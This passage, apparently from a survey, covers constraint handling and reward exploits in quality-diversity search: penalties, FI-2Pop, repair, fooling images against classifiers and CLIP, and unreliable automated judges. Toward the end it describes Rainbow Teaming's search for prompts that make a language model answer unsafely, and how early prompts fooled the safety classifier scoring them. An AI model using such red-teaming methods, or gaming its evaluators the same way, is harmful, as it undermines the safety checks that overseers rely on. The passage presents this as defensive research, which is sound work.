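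## Constraints and separate archives for infeasible solutions

Re-testing doesn't remove an exploit that works every time. Once someone has recognized it, though, the designer can forbid it with a constraint, a condition that every acceptable solution has to meet. For the toppling tower from the first section, the constraint might be that the body never tilts more than 30 degrees. The search problem becomes

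$$\text{maximize } f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x) \le 0 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m,$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the amount by which $x$ exceeds limit $i$. For the tilt rule, $g$ is the largest tilt minus 30 degrees. A feasible solution meets every constraint, and an infeasible one breaks at least one.

Constraints are particularly hard for evolutionary search because two feasible parents can have infeasible offspring. A designer can discard infeasible solutions, subtract a penalty from their scores, repair them, or evolve them separately until they become feasible. Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008) described these usual remedies in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization* and found no consensus on which was best.

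### Discarding violators

The simplest option is to discard infeasible solutions, as MAP-Elites does, so that the archive holds only feasible ones. But the search then can't breed from the discarded solutions, and if feasible solutions are rare, it may never find one. *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (2025), a set of test problems for programs that generate game content, shows how hard finding one can be. Its searches for Super Mario Bros and Lode Runner levels consistently ended with no feasible level in the final population. Two of the benchmark's scores give every infeasible level zero, which has much the same effect as discarding, since a nearly feasible level then scores no better than one that is far from feasible.

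Sometimes the designer can build the rule into the generator. An early system for evolving spaceships in the video game Space Engineers built each ship around corridors, so that all its areas were connected. This made the ships look unnatural, and *Preference-Learning Emitters for Mixed-Initiative Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) describes a later version that added outer hulls to hide the problem.

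### Choosing the size of a penalty

A penalty keeps infeasible solutions in the competition but lowers their scores:

$$W(x) = f(x) - \lambda\, v(x),$$

where $v(x)$ is the total violation and $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of violation costs. Everything depends on $\lambda$.

In an invented example, four robots belong in the niche for bodies 2 to 3 metres tall, and a rule limits how far they can tilt. A tower covers 1.4 metres by toppling over. A lurching walker covers 1.0 metres but tilts 10 degrees past the limit. A shuffler stays within the limit but covers only 0.3 metres. The search hasn't yet found the fourth robot, an upright strider that would cover 1.3 metres. A small mutation of the lurching walker would produce the strider, but the tower and the shuffler are both far from it.

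| Robot | Distance (m) | Tilt over the limit | Score, $\lambda = 0.001$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toppling tower | 1.4 | 60° | 1.34 | 0.80 | −4.60 |
| Lurching walker | 1.0 | 10° | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Cautious shuffler | 0.3 | 0° | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Upright strider | 1.3 | 0° | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

With the smallest penalty, the tower remains the elite and would beat even the strider. With the largest, the shuffler beats both the tower and the lurching walker, so the archive discards the lurching walker and the search loses its most likely route to the strider. Only the middle penalty makes the lurching walker the elite, so the search can breed from it and find the strider.

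The lurching walker beats the tower if $\lambda$ is above 0.008 and beats the shuffler if $\lambda$ is below 0.07. A designer would have to know all the robots in advance to calculate this range. Kimbrough and colleagues likewise objected that nobody can derive the right size of a penalty from basic principles.

Choosing the penalty is harder in a QD search because the same one has to suit every niche. Suppose another niche holds heavy robots, whose walkers cover a tenth of the distances in the table, while a tower falls as far as before. The lurching walker now beats the tower only if $\lambda$ is above 0.026 and beats the shuffler only if $\lambda$ is below 0.007, so no value lets it beat both.

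Penalties are still in use. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Tung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used a variant of MAP-Elites to arrange objects on a table so that a robot could tell which one its operator was steering towards. Objects had to stay within the workspace, at least 12 cm from each other and 15 cm from the robot's gripper, and each violation lowered a layout's score. In six test scenes, the search filled between 374 and 400 of the 400 niches.

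Tung and colleagues describe the archives as holding hundreds of feasible layouts, but also say that the penalties only discourage infeasible ones from entering. Since MAP-Elites lets any solution into an empty niche, the coverage of 93.5% to 100% could include infeasible layouts, and the paper doesn't report how many there are. Counting only feasible elites would show how much of the coverage they account for. For the layouts it evaluated, the team separately checked whether the arm could reach each object without a collision.

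### Repair by integer programming

Repair changes an infeasible solution until it meets the rules. In *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2020) applied it to a simplified version of The Legend of Zelda, in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door. They trained a neural network on 50 human-made levels and had it generate 1,000 imitations, of which only 24.3% were playable.

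They then passed each level to a solver for integer programs, which are problems with whole-number variables and linear constraints. Yes-or-no variables recorded which object stood on each tile. Some constraints were simple, such as requiring exactly one player, one key and one door. To guarantee a path, the program treated the player as a source of water and the key and door as drains that each needed one unit. Walls blocked the flow, so the water could reach the key and door only if the player could too.

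The solver looked for the level closest to the original among those that met these constraints, counting 1 for each tile an object moved and 10 for each object deleted. Every repaired level was playable, and repairs took 0.13 seconds on average. The repaired levels were also more similar to the human-made levels than the network's own playable levels were, measured by how often each two-by-two tile pattern occurred.

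Repair can reduce diversity. Two levels with gaps at different places in the outer wall became identical once the solver had filled both gaps, and 14.9% of the repaired levels were duplicates. A QD algorithm would also have to measure the descriptor after the repair, because the repair might move a solution into another niche.

The method needs rules that a solver can handle and a sensible measure of how much a repair changes. *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* warns that both the repair and its cost can be hard to define, and that results are very sensitive to these choices. For example, it isn't obvious whether to repair a toppling tower robot with wider feet, a shorter body or slower movements, each of which would produce a different robot.

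### Evolving infeasible solutions separately

Kimbrough and colleagues' method, the feasible-infeasible two-population genetic algorithm (FI-2Pop), needs neither a penalty nor a repair procedure.

1. Test every solution and place it in the feasible or the infeasible population.
2. In the feasible population, choose parents by score alone.
3. In the infeasible population, choose parents by how little they violate the constraints, and ignore their scores.
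4. Mutate and recombine parents within each population.
5. Test the offspring and put each one in the population where it belongs, whatever its parents were.
6. Trim both populations to size and repeat.

In the tilt example, the tower and the lurching walker would both be in the infeasible population, where they would not compete with feasible robots. The lurching walker ranks higher because it is only 10 degrees over the limit, and the tower's 1.4 metres do not affect the ranking. If the lurching walker's offspring include the strider, the strider moves to the feasible population and beats the shuffler there.

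Kimbrough and colleagues traced one run on a benchmark problem with three continuous and four yes-or-no variables, where lower scores were better. The feasible and infeasible populations each held 50 solutions. By generation 136, the feasible population had come within about 0.5% of the best known value, 4.5796, and after 5,000 generations it had practically reached it. The infeasible population produced about three feasible offspring per generation throughout the run. It also preserved the correct combination of the four yes-or-no variables, which first appeared among the feasible solutions in generation 20 and then disappeared. The combination appeared among the infeasible solutions in generation 26 and stayed there for most of the run.

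On another problem, the method found its first feasible solution only after more than 2,500 generations. A search that discarded every infeasible solution could not have reached it by gradual improvement. Kimbrough and colleagues also noted that discarding might work better when the best solution lies far from the constraint boundaries but some nearly as good lie close to them. The infeasible population may then draw the search towards the second-best solutions.

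### Two groups in every niche

In *Talakat*, Khalifa, Lee and colleagues (2018) added the method to MAP-Elites to design levels for "bullet hell" games, in which the player dodges dense streams of projectiles. They had first tried plain MAP-Elites. Each level contained spawners, which are invisible objects that fire bullets or create more spawners. Some levels produced millions of spawners in a fraction of a second, and simulating these levels took so long that the search could hardly explore.

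Constrained MAP-Elites keeps a feasible and an infeasible group in each niche. A new level goes into a different niche from its parents if its descriptor differs from theirs, and joins the feasible or infeasible group depending on whether it meets the constraints. Each niche could hold 50 levels across both groups, and when it overflowed, the algorithm removed the weakest infeasible levels first.

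Feasible levels scored higher the longer a game-playing program survived in them. The descriptor measured how varied the program's movements were, how many bullets came near it and how much of the screen the bullets covered. Each of the three measures had 11 values, which gave 1,331 niches. A feasible level had to stay under a maximum number of spawners and show at least ten bullets in more than half of its frames. Without the second rule, empty levels could have scored well because they are the easiest to survive.

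The score for infeasible levels was survival multiplied by the share of frames that contained bullets. FI-2Pop, by contrast, scores infeasible solutions only by their constraint violations. The score also had no term for the number of spawners, so it did not directly reward a level with too many spawners for having fewer.

Khalifa and colleagues ran nine 24-hour searches, each with a different combination of reaction speed and planning time for the game-playing program. Searches with faster-reacting programs generally found more top-scoring levels that demanded varied movement. One search found far fewer top-scoring levels than the rest, for unknown reasons. The paper gives no figures for plain MAP-Elites, so we can't tell how much the infeasible groups helped.

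*Empowering Quality Diversity in Dungeon Design with Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues, 2019) uses the same arrangement in a tool for designing game dungeons. The designer draws a room and picks two features, such as symmetry and the number of corridors and chambers. The tool fills a grid with alternative rooms and updates it as the designer edits. A dungeon is feasible if the player can reach every open tile from the starting room, and the tool marks unreachable rooms in red.

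The tests used rooms of 13 by 7 tiles, started with 1,000 mutated rooms and kept up to 25 rooms per niche. In one run, the elites' average score was 0.872 and the highest was 0.956. In another, 8 niches were empty at generation 3,722 and one at generation 7,088. These runs included no comparison with another method, and designers had not yet tried the tool in a study.

Ranking infeasible solutions by violation alone can favor those that are close to feasible but will never lead to good solutions. A walker that stands still and leans 31 degrees would rank above the lurching one. Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros (2022), in *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation*, tried to correct this for Space Engineers ships, which had to contain every required part and have no overlapping blocks. For each infeasible parent, they recorded how often it produced feasible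 offspring and how those offspring scored. They trained a neural network to predict the product of the two and used the prediction as the parent's score.

In plain FI-2Pop, the best ship's score, averaged over 20 runs, rose from 2.89 to 2.97. The results were less clear with constrained MAP-Elites on a 32-by-32 grid of niches.

| Version of constrained MAP-Elites | Best score | Average score | Coverage |
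|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.58 | 1.29 | 6.2% |
| Learned score for infeasible ships | 2.59 | 1.30 | 5.8% |
| Learned score, parents from the best niches | 2.80 | 1.88 | 4.3% |
| Learned score, automatic switching between settings | 2.75 | 1.38 | 6.0% |

The learned score made almost no difference on its own. Results improved when the search also took parents from the highest-scoring niches. Gallotta and colleagues didn't test this way of choosing parents with the standard infeasible score, so the learned score may have contributed little to the improvement. Half the niches were impossible to fill, so coverage could not exceed 50%.

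Feasible solutions can be selected for novelty instead of quality. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) does this when evolving pictures of spaceships for games. Infeasible pictures, such as ships with disconnected pixels, still evolve towards feasibility.

### Exploits that satisfy the constraints

A constraint excludes only the behaviour its author described. Under the tilt rule, a tower 2.8 metres tall can lean exactly 30 degrees and stop. Its centre of mass starts 1.4 metres above the ground, so it moves $1.4 \times \sin 30° = 0.7$ metres without taking a step. The leaning tower is feasible and beats the shuffler. Only a better walker, such as the strider, can displace it.

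Search tends to end near such limits. In Kimbrough and colleagues' run, the average violation in the infeasible population fell from 0.28 in the first hundred generations to 0.013 in the last hundred, while the feasible population approached the limit from the other side. This is often desirable, because the best legitimate solution to a constrained problem may well lie at a limit. For example, the bridge that uses the least steel only just bears the required load. An elite close to a limit therefore isn't necessarily an exploit, but it deserves inspection if the limit only roughly described what the designer wanted.

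Zhang and colleagues gave the example of a Zelda level with the player, key and door side by side, which is technically playable though no human designer would want it. When they used the solver to repair random levels, the shortest path from key to door averaged 7.8 tiles, compared with 12.5 in the human levels. When they repaired the network's imitations, the average rose only to 8.6. All the repaired levels met the constraints, which required a path but did not require it to be long.

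Khalifa and colleagues' rules leave a similar gap. A level that keeps ten bullets in a far corner for just over half the time is feasible and very easy to survive. Here the descriptor helps because it records how many bullets come near the player, which confines such levels to the low-risk niches.

The program that checks the constraints can have a flaw. If it measured tilt only at the end of the trial, a tower that somersaulted and landed upright would pass. The scheduling program that skipped 99 of its 100 transactions passed a real validity check because of a similar flaw.

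Some ways of enforcing constraints make a faulty check more dangerous. FI-2Pop selects infeasible solutions only by their results on the check, so it breeds them towards whatever passes, including a loophole. For robot manipulation, Garrabé and colleagues used a variant of MAP-Elites that applies a yes-or-no test of success and prefers successful solutions as parents. If a gripper that had sunk into a simulated mug passed the test, the search would prefer to breed from that grasp over valid grasps that narrowly failed. Garrabé and colleagues say the main difficulty of the method is finding a suitable combination of test, score and descriptor.

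A correct constraint can still leave a misleading descriptor in place. Linearity, a feature in Alvarez and colleagues' tool, is meant to be high when few paths connect a room's doors. They note that it can also be high when no path connects them. The reachability rule wouldn't necessarily exclude such a room, because the player might be able to enter each part of it from a different neighbouring room.

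### Finding the next constraint in the archive

Adding a constraint can be worthwhile even if it leads to another exploit, because an archive reduces the work needed in the next round. In the first section's four-niche archive, a rule against toppling removes only the tallest niche's elite. Constrained MAP-Elites moves that elite, the tower, to the niche's infeasible group and replaces it with the best remaining feasible robot.

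An archive can also show how each constraint affects the score. *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems* (Fioravanzo and Iacca, 2019) used the constraint violations as the features. Each constraint had five levels, from no violation to a violation of more than 1, so two constraints made a grid of 25 niches with the fully feasible solutions in one corner. If scores improve sharply one step outside that corner, the constraint on that axis is greatly limiting the score. It may be blocking an exploit, or it may be stricter than necessary.

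Fioravanzo and Iacca's method was weak at finding feasible solutions. They tested it on 18 benchmark problems with 25 runs each. With small mutations and ten variables, every run found a feasible solution on 5 problems, some runs did on another 5, and none did on the other 8. Most of the failures involved equality constraints, which random changes rarely satisfy. They suggested adding a technique that starts with loose limits and gradually tightens them.

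Infeasible solutions can supply the same information without a special grid. In generation 236 of Kimbrough and colleagues' run, the infeasible population contained a solution with a score of 4.470, better than the feasible optimum of 4.580. It broke only one constraint, reaching 4.87 where the limit was 4.64. The user could then ask whether the improvement justified raising that limit. *Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes an algorithm that keeps an archive of infeasible solutions that beat the main population on the objectives. It isn't a QD algorithm, but a similar archive would give a designer a list of the solutions each rule excluded.

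Whether to relax a constraint depends on why it exists. *Preference-Based Constraint Handling for Multi-Objective Design-Decision Optimisation* (2026) separates negotiable limits, which people may relax for a result they prefer, from constraints that must always hold. A budget might be negotiable, but a limit added to stop an exploit usually isn't, because breaking that limit is how the exploit got its better score.

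These studies show that archives can display useful evidence, but none of them measured whether people who see an archive find the next loophole sooner than people who see a single optimum. Exploit detectors in program search automate part of this work, but a designer choosing among the elites still has to notice that something is wrong. Khalifa and colleagues discovered the runaway spawners because their search had slowed drastically, a warning they would not have had from a level that was dull but quick to simulate.

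## Archives in which every niche holds an exploit

An archive may show a designer the next loophole, but it offers a way around that loophole only if some legitimate elites survive. That depends on how the flaw relates to the descriptor. If exploiting the flaw raises the score in only some niches, legitimate solutions can remain in the others. But if exploits can take any descriptor value and still outscore the legitimate solutions, the archive may end up containing only exploits.

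### Which niches a flaw can reach

For each niche $c$, let $h(c)$ be the highest score that a legitimate solution can get there and $e(c)$ the highest score that an exploit can get. (If no exploit has a descriptor in that niche, set $e(c) = -\infty$.) After a search long enough to find both, the number of legitimate elites is

$$\left|\{\, c : h(c) > e(c) \,\}\right| .$$

Suppose an archive of walking robots has 25 levels of body height and four possible numbers of legs, which makes 100 niches. The best legitimate robot in each niche covers 1.0 metre, and any exploit covers 1.4. If the flaw is the familiar one that rewards toppling, and toppling works only in the top three height levels, exploits fill $3 \times 4 = 12$ niches. The designer still has 88 walkers, including some with each number of legs.

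Now suppose the flaw is in the simulated floor, which gives a free push to any foot that sinks into it. Every robot has feet, whatever its height or number of legs, so this exploit reaches all 100 niches.

| Flaw | Niches it reaches | Legitimate elites left | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100% | 100.0 |
| Toppling | 12 | 88 | 100% | 104.8 |
| Sinking feet | 100 | 0 | 100% | 140.0 |

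The exploits leave coverage unchanged and raise the QD-score, as in the first section's four-niche archive. A finer grid would only store more copies of the exploit. A feature that varies with the flaw, such as how deep the feet sink, would help because robots that stay on top of the floor would have their own niches, but a designer who knew to measure that could fix the floor instead.

If an exploit can work in every niche, MAP-Elites spreads it fairly easily. Once a solution that uses the exploit becomes the elite of one niche, the algorithm copies and mutates it as often as any other elite, and some of the offspring land in new niches. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that elites from very different niches often share ingredients. For example, all the fast walking controllers might rely on the same high-frequency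 oscillator even though their gaits look very different. Vassiliades and Mouret propose a way of producing offspring that uses these similarities. If the elites shared a way of exploiting a simulator flaw, this method would presumably spread the exploit faster.

### One champion for each of 1,000 image classes

The best-known archive of this kind comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which used MAP-Elites to evolve images for AlexNet to classify. AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet. For any image $x$, it outputs a confidence $p_c(x)$ for each class $c$ of 1,000, such as starfish or baseball, and these confidences add up to 1.

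The archive had one niche for each of 1,000 classes. Every new image competed in all the niches at once and became the champion of class $c$ if $p_c(x)$ was higher than for any earlier image. The team hoped to get recognizable pictures, which was reasonable because visitors to the website Picbreeder had already evolved some by repeatedly choosing the pictures they liked, and AlexNet's label for these often matched what the person had seen in them.

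Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of representing an image. The direct encoding stored three colour values for every pixel, which started as random noise and mutated independently. The indirect encoding, which Picbreeder also used, evolved a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position, which makes symmetrical and repeating patterns easy to produce.

With the direct encoding, the champions looked like television static. After 20,000 generations their median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 classes had a champion with at least 99% confidence. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Its champions were bold, regular patterns, and a viewer would not have guessed the intended class from most of them.

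Those scores were as high as the scores of real photographs. AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on 50,000 photographs outside its training set, and 86.7% on the ones it labelled correctly. A designer therefore couldn't have removed the exploits by setting a threshold on confidence.

The team had first tried a simpler problem, recognizing handwritten digits, with a small network called LeNet. Within 200 generations, images from both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% but looked nothing like digits.

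### Why the flaw reached every class

A classifier only has to tell its classes apart, so it can rely on any feature that distinguishes one from the rest. The starfish champion had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the baseball champion had red stitching on white. Many champions repeated one such element many times. When the team erased some of the repeats, the confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that the network was adding up local details and making little use of the object's overall shape.

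Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is geometrical. The classifier divides the space of all possible images among its classes, and real photographs occupy a tiny part of that space. The region assigned to a class can therefore be far larger than the part containing photographs, and an image deep inside the region can get high confidence without resembling any of them. Every class has such a region, so every niche could hold such an image. The same network also supplied both the descriptor and the score, so a single error could put an image in the starfish niche and give it the highest score there.

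The exploit worked less well for 130 neighbouring classes of mostly dogs and cats. ImageNet has many more classes for these animals than for cars, for example. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, and both could be true. The network was trained on more pictures of cats and dogs, so it may have learned to recognise them better. Or the search may have struggled because the network's confidences across all classes add up to 1. An image for the Japanese spaniel class has to score high there and low for the Blenheim spaniel, and a pattern that suggests spaniels in general doesn't do both. Either way, a low confidence doesn't mean the champion is a picture of a dog, since it may just be a weak exploit.

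### Other networks and retraining

If an image exploits the peculiarities of one network, a different network should label it differently. Nguyen and colleagues first tested this by training two copies of the same ImageNet network from different random starting points. On average, 64.4% of the images evolved for one copy got the same label from the other, but both copies were at least 99% confident in only 6.1% of cases.

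Agreement was much lower between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet to 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. For comparison, AlexNet labelled about 57% of real photographs correctly and GoogLeNet about 69%. A recognizable picture would therefore have been far more likely to pass this test than a typical champion, though a sizeable minority of real photographs would also fail it.

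The team then scored each image by the average confidence of three networks with different designs. After 4,000 generations, evolution had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median across classes was 65.2%. A second network is therefore much better used to check a finished archive than as part of the score, because the search will look for images that also fool any network in the score.

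Retraining gave mixed results. For the digits, the team added 6,000 fooling images to LeNet's training set as an eleventh class, retrained the network, evolved new fooling images against it, and repeated this until they had a fifteenth network. Median confidence on the evolved images dropped to 72.52% at one point but was 99.15% at the end, when fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. An archive with one champion per niche gives the network few examples to learn from, and *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* warns that a niche may contain many unseen exploits that survive the training.

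For ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the network seems to have learned to detect the encoding rather than the absence of a real object, since it classified 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from Picbreeder as fooling images. In a new search with the same encoding, it would therefore have rejected many of the pictures the team had originally hoped to find.

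### Image classifiers since then

Classifiers newer than AlexNet have the same weakness. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and two newer designs, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. It first used the original settings, which allowed 2,000 images per class for the indirect encoding and 8,000 for the direct one, and then raised both limits to 50,000. The table gives the median confidence of the champions.

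| Classifier | Indirect, original budget | Indirect, 50,000 per class | Direct, original budget | Direct, 50,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 99.2% | 25.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 81.8% | 28.7% | 79.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 92.4% | 95.1% | 99.5% |

The direct encoding's low score in 2014 now seems to be due to too few images, since the same method reached 99.9% on AlexNet with about six times as many. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool. Although the transformer is the newest of the three networks, it was the easiest to fool with the direct encoding.

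Gupta and colleagues also did without the archive. Their method starts with a black image, changes one randomly chosen pixel at a time and keeps the change if the confidence for the target class rises. It reached median confidences of 97% to 99.6% on the three networks while altering less than 4% of the pixels. MAP-Elites therefore didn't create the problem in 2014, and any search that scored images by the network's confidence would probably have run into it, one class at a time.

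Retraining helped less than it had in 2014. It worked against the direct encoding on ResNet-50, where the median fell from 79.5% to 2.6%, but in the other five combinations of network and encoding the median changed by less than ten percentage points. One reason may be that Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, while Nguyen and colleagues had trained the whole network for about ten days. So standard classifiers still had little resistance to such images at the end of 2025. All three designs date from 2020 or earlier, so the results don't show how the newest image models of 2026 would do.

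Models that match images to captions can make it even easier to fill an archive with exploits, because one image can score highly on many captions. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) tested this on CLIP, which scores how similar an image and a caption are. They optimized a single image for 25 ImageNet classes at once. CLIP scored it higher than 99.92% of the real photographs of those classes when both were paired with the photograph's class name. On the 975 classes they had not targeted, the image still beat 87.3% of the photographs on average.

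AlexNet's confidences for an image add up to 100%, so no image could score above 50% for more than one class, and evolution had to find a different exploit for almost every niche. CLIP's similarities have no fixed total, so in an archive with one niche per caption and CLIP's similarity as the score, a single image could become the champion of hundreds of niches. That archive would at least look suspicious, because the same image would appear in so many niches.

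Freiberger and colleagues found similar weaknesses in two newer models, BLIP and SigLIP. They also adjusted CLIP to bring its internal representations of images and captions closer together. The old fooling image then beat only 3.2% of the photographs, but a new one optimized against the adjusted model beat 63.2%.

### Rainbow Teaming's first evaluator

Anyone could see that the champions in the image archive were nonsense, but the failure is harder to notice when the elites are text and nobody has time to read them all. Dharna and colleagues include Mikayel Samvelyan's first-hand account of such a case. The project was a form of red teaming, in which developers probe a language model for weaknesses so that they can fix them. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites to find prompts that lead a model to give unsafe responses. Its archive had 100 niches,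 one for each pairing of ten risk categories with ten prompt styles.

At first, a classifier scored each prompt by estimating the probability that the target model's response was unsafe. The search found prompts that worked, but it also found prompts so unlike ordinary text that they confused both the target model and the classifier. The target responded safely to these prompts, but the classifier rated the responses unsafe, so the prompts entered the archive as successes. According to Samvelyan, the archive filled up with prompts that didn't work.

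The published system's method of assigning niches may help explain how this could spread. The system first picks a niche, then has a language model rewrite an existing prompt to suit it, and files the result there without checking whether it belongs. Text that confuses the classifier could therefore appear under any risk and any style.

Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the score with a comparison. A language model judge compares the target's responses to the new prompt and to the current elite, and picks the more unsafe one. It repeats this several times, with the responses in both orders, and the majority vote determines the result.

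The team later ran the two versions side by side. The version with the score did better according to Llama Guard, the classifier whose probability it was maximizing, but worse according to GPT-4, which had played no part in the search. Its prompts also looked worse to the researchers. It soon stopped updating its archive, because a probability can't exceed 1 and so a prompt that scores 1 can't be replaced, even if its success is false. The version with the judge compared prompts instead, which set no such limit, and it kept replacing elites even after every niche held a successful prompt.

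The judge in this experiment was a different and more general model than the classifier and had several votes, so the result doesn't show that comparing is safer than scoring in general. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested both formats with the same four language models as judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* and got the opposite result. They took the response that a judge had liked less and rewrote it to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without improving it. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the two responses directly, but in 9% when it scored each one separately.

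In another test, both responses followed formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave both the same score at least 84.6% of the time, but declared a tie in at most 7.3% of cases when they had to compare them.

The two findings are compatible, because a judge that seldom declares a tie lets the archive keep changing when a capped score would have frozen it, but also lets irrelevant differences decide which entry holds a niche. Over thousands of comparisons, the elites could drift towards whatever style the judge favours. Tripathi and colleagues add that pairwise judgments can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Samvelyan and colleagues had more reason to trust their judge because GPT-4 and Llama Guard, used as outside checks, rated more than 90% of the final prompts successful in the main tests on models without extra safety instructions. Four of the researchers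 also labelled a mixed sample of 100 responses. They agreed with one another 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time.

### Why variety is no evidence of honesty

Variety in an archive does not show that its solutions are legitimate. MAP-Elites keeps one solution for each descriptor value, so variety shows only that the search reached many of those values. If a flaw is compatible with all of them, the algorithm will produce a hundred versions of the exploit as readily as a hundred different walkers. The descriptor can also be wrong, as in a puzzle archive that Dharna and colleagues describe, where misleading labels made simple programs look diverse.

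The fooling images varied widely and included grids, stripes, spirals and dots. Images for related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, looked somewhat alike, but separate runs produced different images for the same class. Nguyen and colleagues had thought that evolution might produce nearly the same image for every class, since other researchers had shown that tiny changes can switch a network's label. The varied images were still exploits, but they showed that the network used different cues for different classes and that each class could be faked in several ways.

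### Telling the two kinds of archive apart

The most informative check is to test the archive with an evaluator that had no influence on the search. In Rainbow Teaming, the gap between Llama Guard's verdicts and GPT-4's exposed the exploit, while Llama Guard's verdicts alone made the worse archive look better. The second evaluator should also differ from the first in design, since it may otherwise make the same mistakes. In the image experiments, about 64% of fooling images kept their label on a retrained copy of the same network, but only about 20% did on a network with a different design.

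Agreement among several evaluators is weaker evidence than it seems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated safety judges with 6,642 human labels of responses from red-teaming experiments. An automated judge had already flagged every response as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful. On a balanced selection, four other judges did little better than chance. For some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. When all but one of the judges misjudged a response, the remaining one usually did too.

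Those figures are lower than they would be for ordinary text, because the sample left out the easy cases that the first judge had rejected. An archive also leaves out those cases, since it contains only what one evaluator rated highly. A second evaluator's accuracy on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on an archive.

Another approach is to change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the score stays high, as randomized simulations do for robots. *FoCLIP* (2025), a study of images optimized to raise CLIP's similarity score, found that converting them to greyscale lowered their scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the original images. A detector based on this difference was right up to 91% of the time. Such a test works best if it was never part of the search. If the score had been calculated from greyscale versions, evolution would probably have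 found images that exploit CLIP without relying on colour.

A designer who has a trustworthy but slow evaluator can run it on every elite and rebuild the archive from the results. *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding* (2021) did this for decks in a card game. The search used a learned model to predict how each deck would play. The researchers then played each elite in a game engine and placed it according to the results. The rebuilt archive still covered the space reasonably well but had holes in several areas. The holes show where the model had put decks in the wrong niches, which a single average error would have hidden.

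If the expensive evaluator is a person, they can check only a sample of the elites. In the example with 100 niches, an inspector who looks at five random elites has a 48% chance of seeing at least one of the 12 toppling towers, and one who looks at 20 has a 94% chance. When the flaw reaches every niche, the inspector will find it in the first elite they check, provided they can recognize the exploit. Exploits are therefore easiest to find in an archive with no legitimate solutions, but such an archive has nothing to replace them with.

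Spot checks can also correct the totals. Suppose an evaluator marks 96 niches as successes, and a person checks 20 of them and confirms five. The best estimate is then $96 \times 5/20 = 24$ real successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* applied the same kind of correction to attack methods. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction, because it tried many variants, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake.

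The correction assumes that errors are equally common everywhere, which is doubtful because the judges' accuracy varied considerably with the subject of the request. Drawing some checks from every region of the grid is therefore better. If the exploits cluster in one corner, as the toppling towers do, these checks will also show which niches are still safe to use.

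## Learning the axes of diversity, and how learned axes are gamed

Exploits cluster in one part of an archive only if the descriptor measures something that separates them from legitimate solutions. In the first section's example, toppling towers won only the tallest niche of an archive sorted by body height, but they could have won every niche of one sorted by colour. Designers usually have to choose the descriptor's features before the search produces any solutions, when they don't yet know which exploits exist. Several methods instead learn the features from similarity judgments, recorded behaviour or a language model's labels.

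The Vendi score, which Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, used to compare search methods, illustrates how much depends on this choice. It estimates how many distinct solutions a collection contains. Take a table of the similarities between every pair of solutions, from 0 to 1, and let $\bar\lambda_1, \dots, \bar\lambda_n$ be its eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1. Then

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar\lambda_i \log \bar\lambda_i\right).$$

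The result is 1 if all $n$ solutions are identical and $n$ if no two have anything in common. A hundred toppling towers in a hundred unrelated colours would score 100 if similarity were based on colour, but about 1 if it were based on movement.

A descriptor can also be relevant but too narrow. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, give the example of a robot that pushes an object. If the descriptor is the object's final position, the search favours new end points but not new routes to them. Cully and colleagues' damaged arm had this problem because its archive held only one posture for each gripper position.

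### From similarity judgments to a descriptor

Judging which of two solutions looks more like a third can be easier than writing a formula for the difference. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced QDHF, a method built on such judgments.

1. Generate random solutions and describe each one with a list of measurements. For a robot arm these might come from the joint angles, and for an image from a neural network.
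2. Show an evaluator three solutions and ask whether the second or the third is more like the first. The evaluator has to pick one.
3. Fit a projection that turns each list of measurements into two numbers, so that the distances between solutions agree with the answers.
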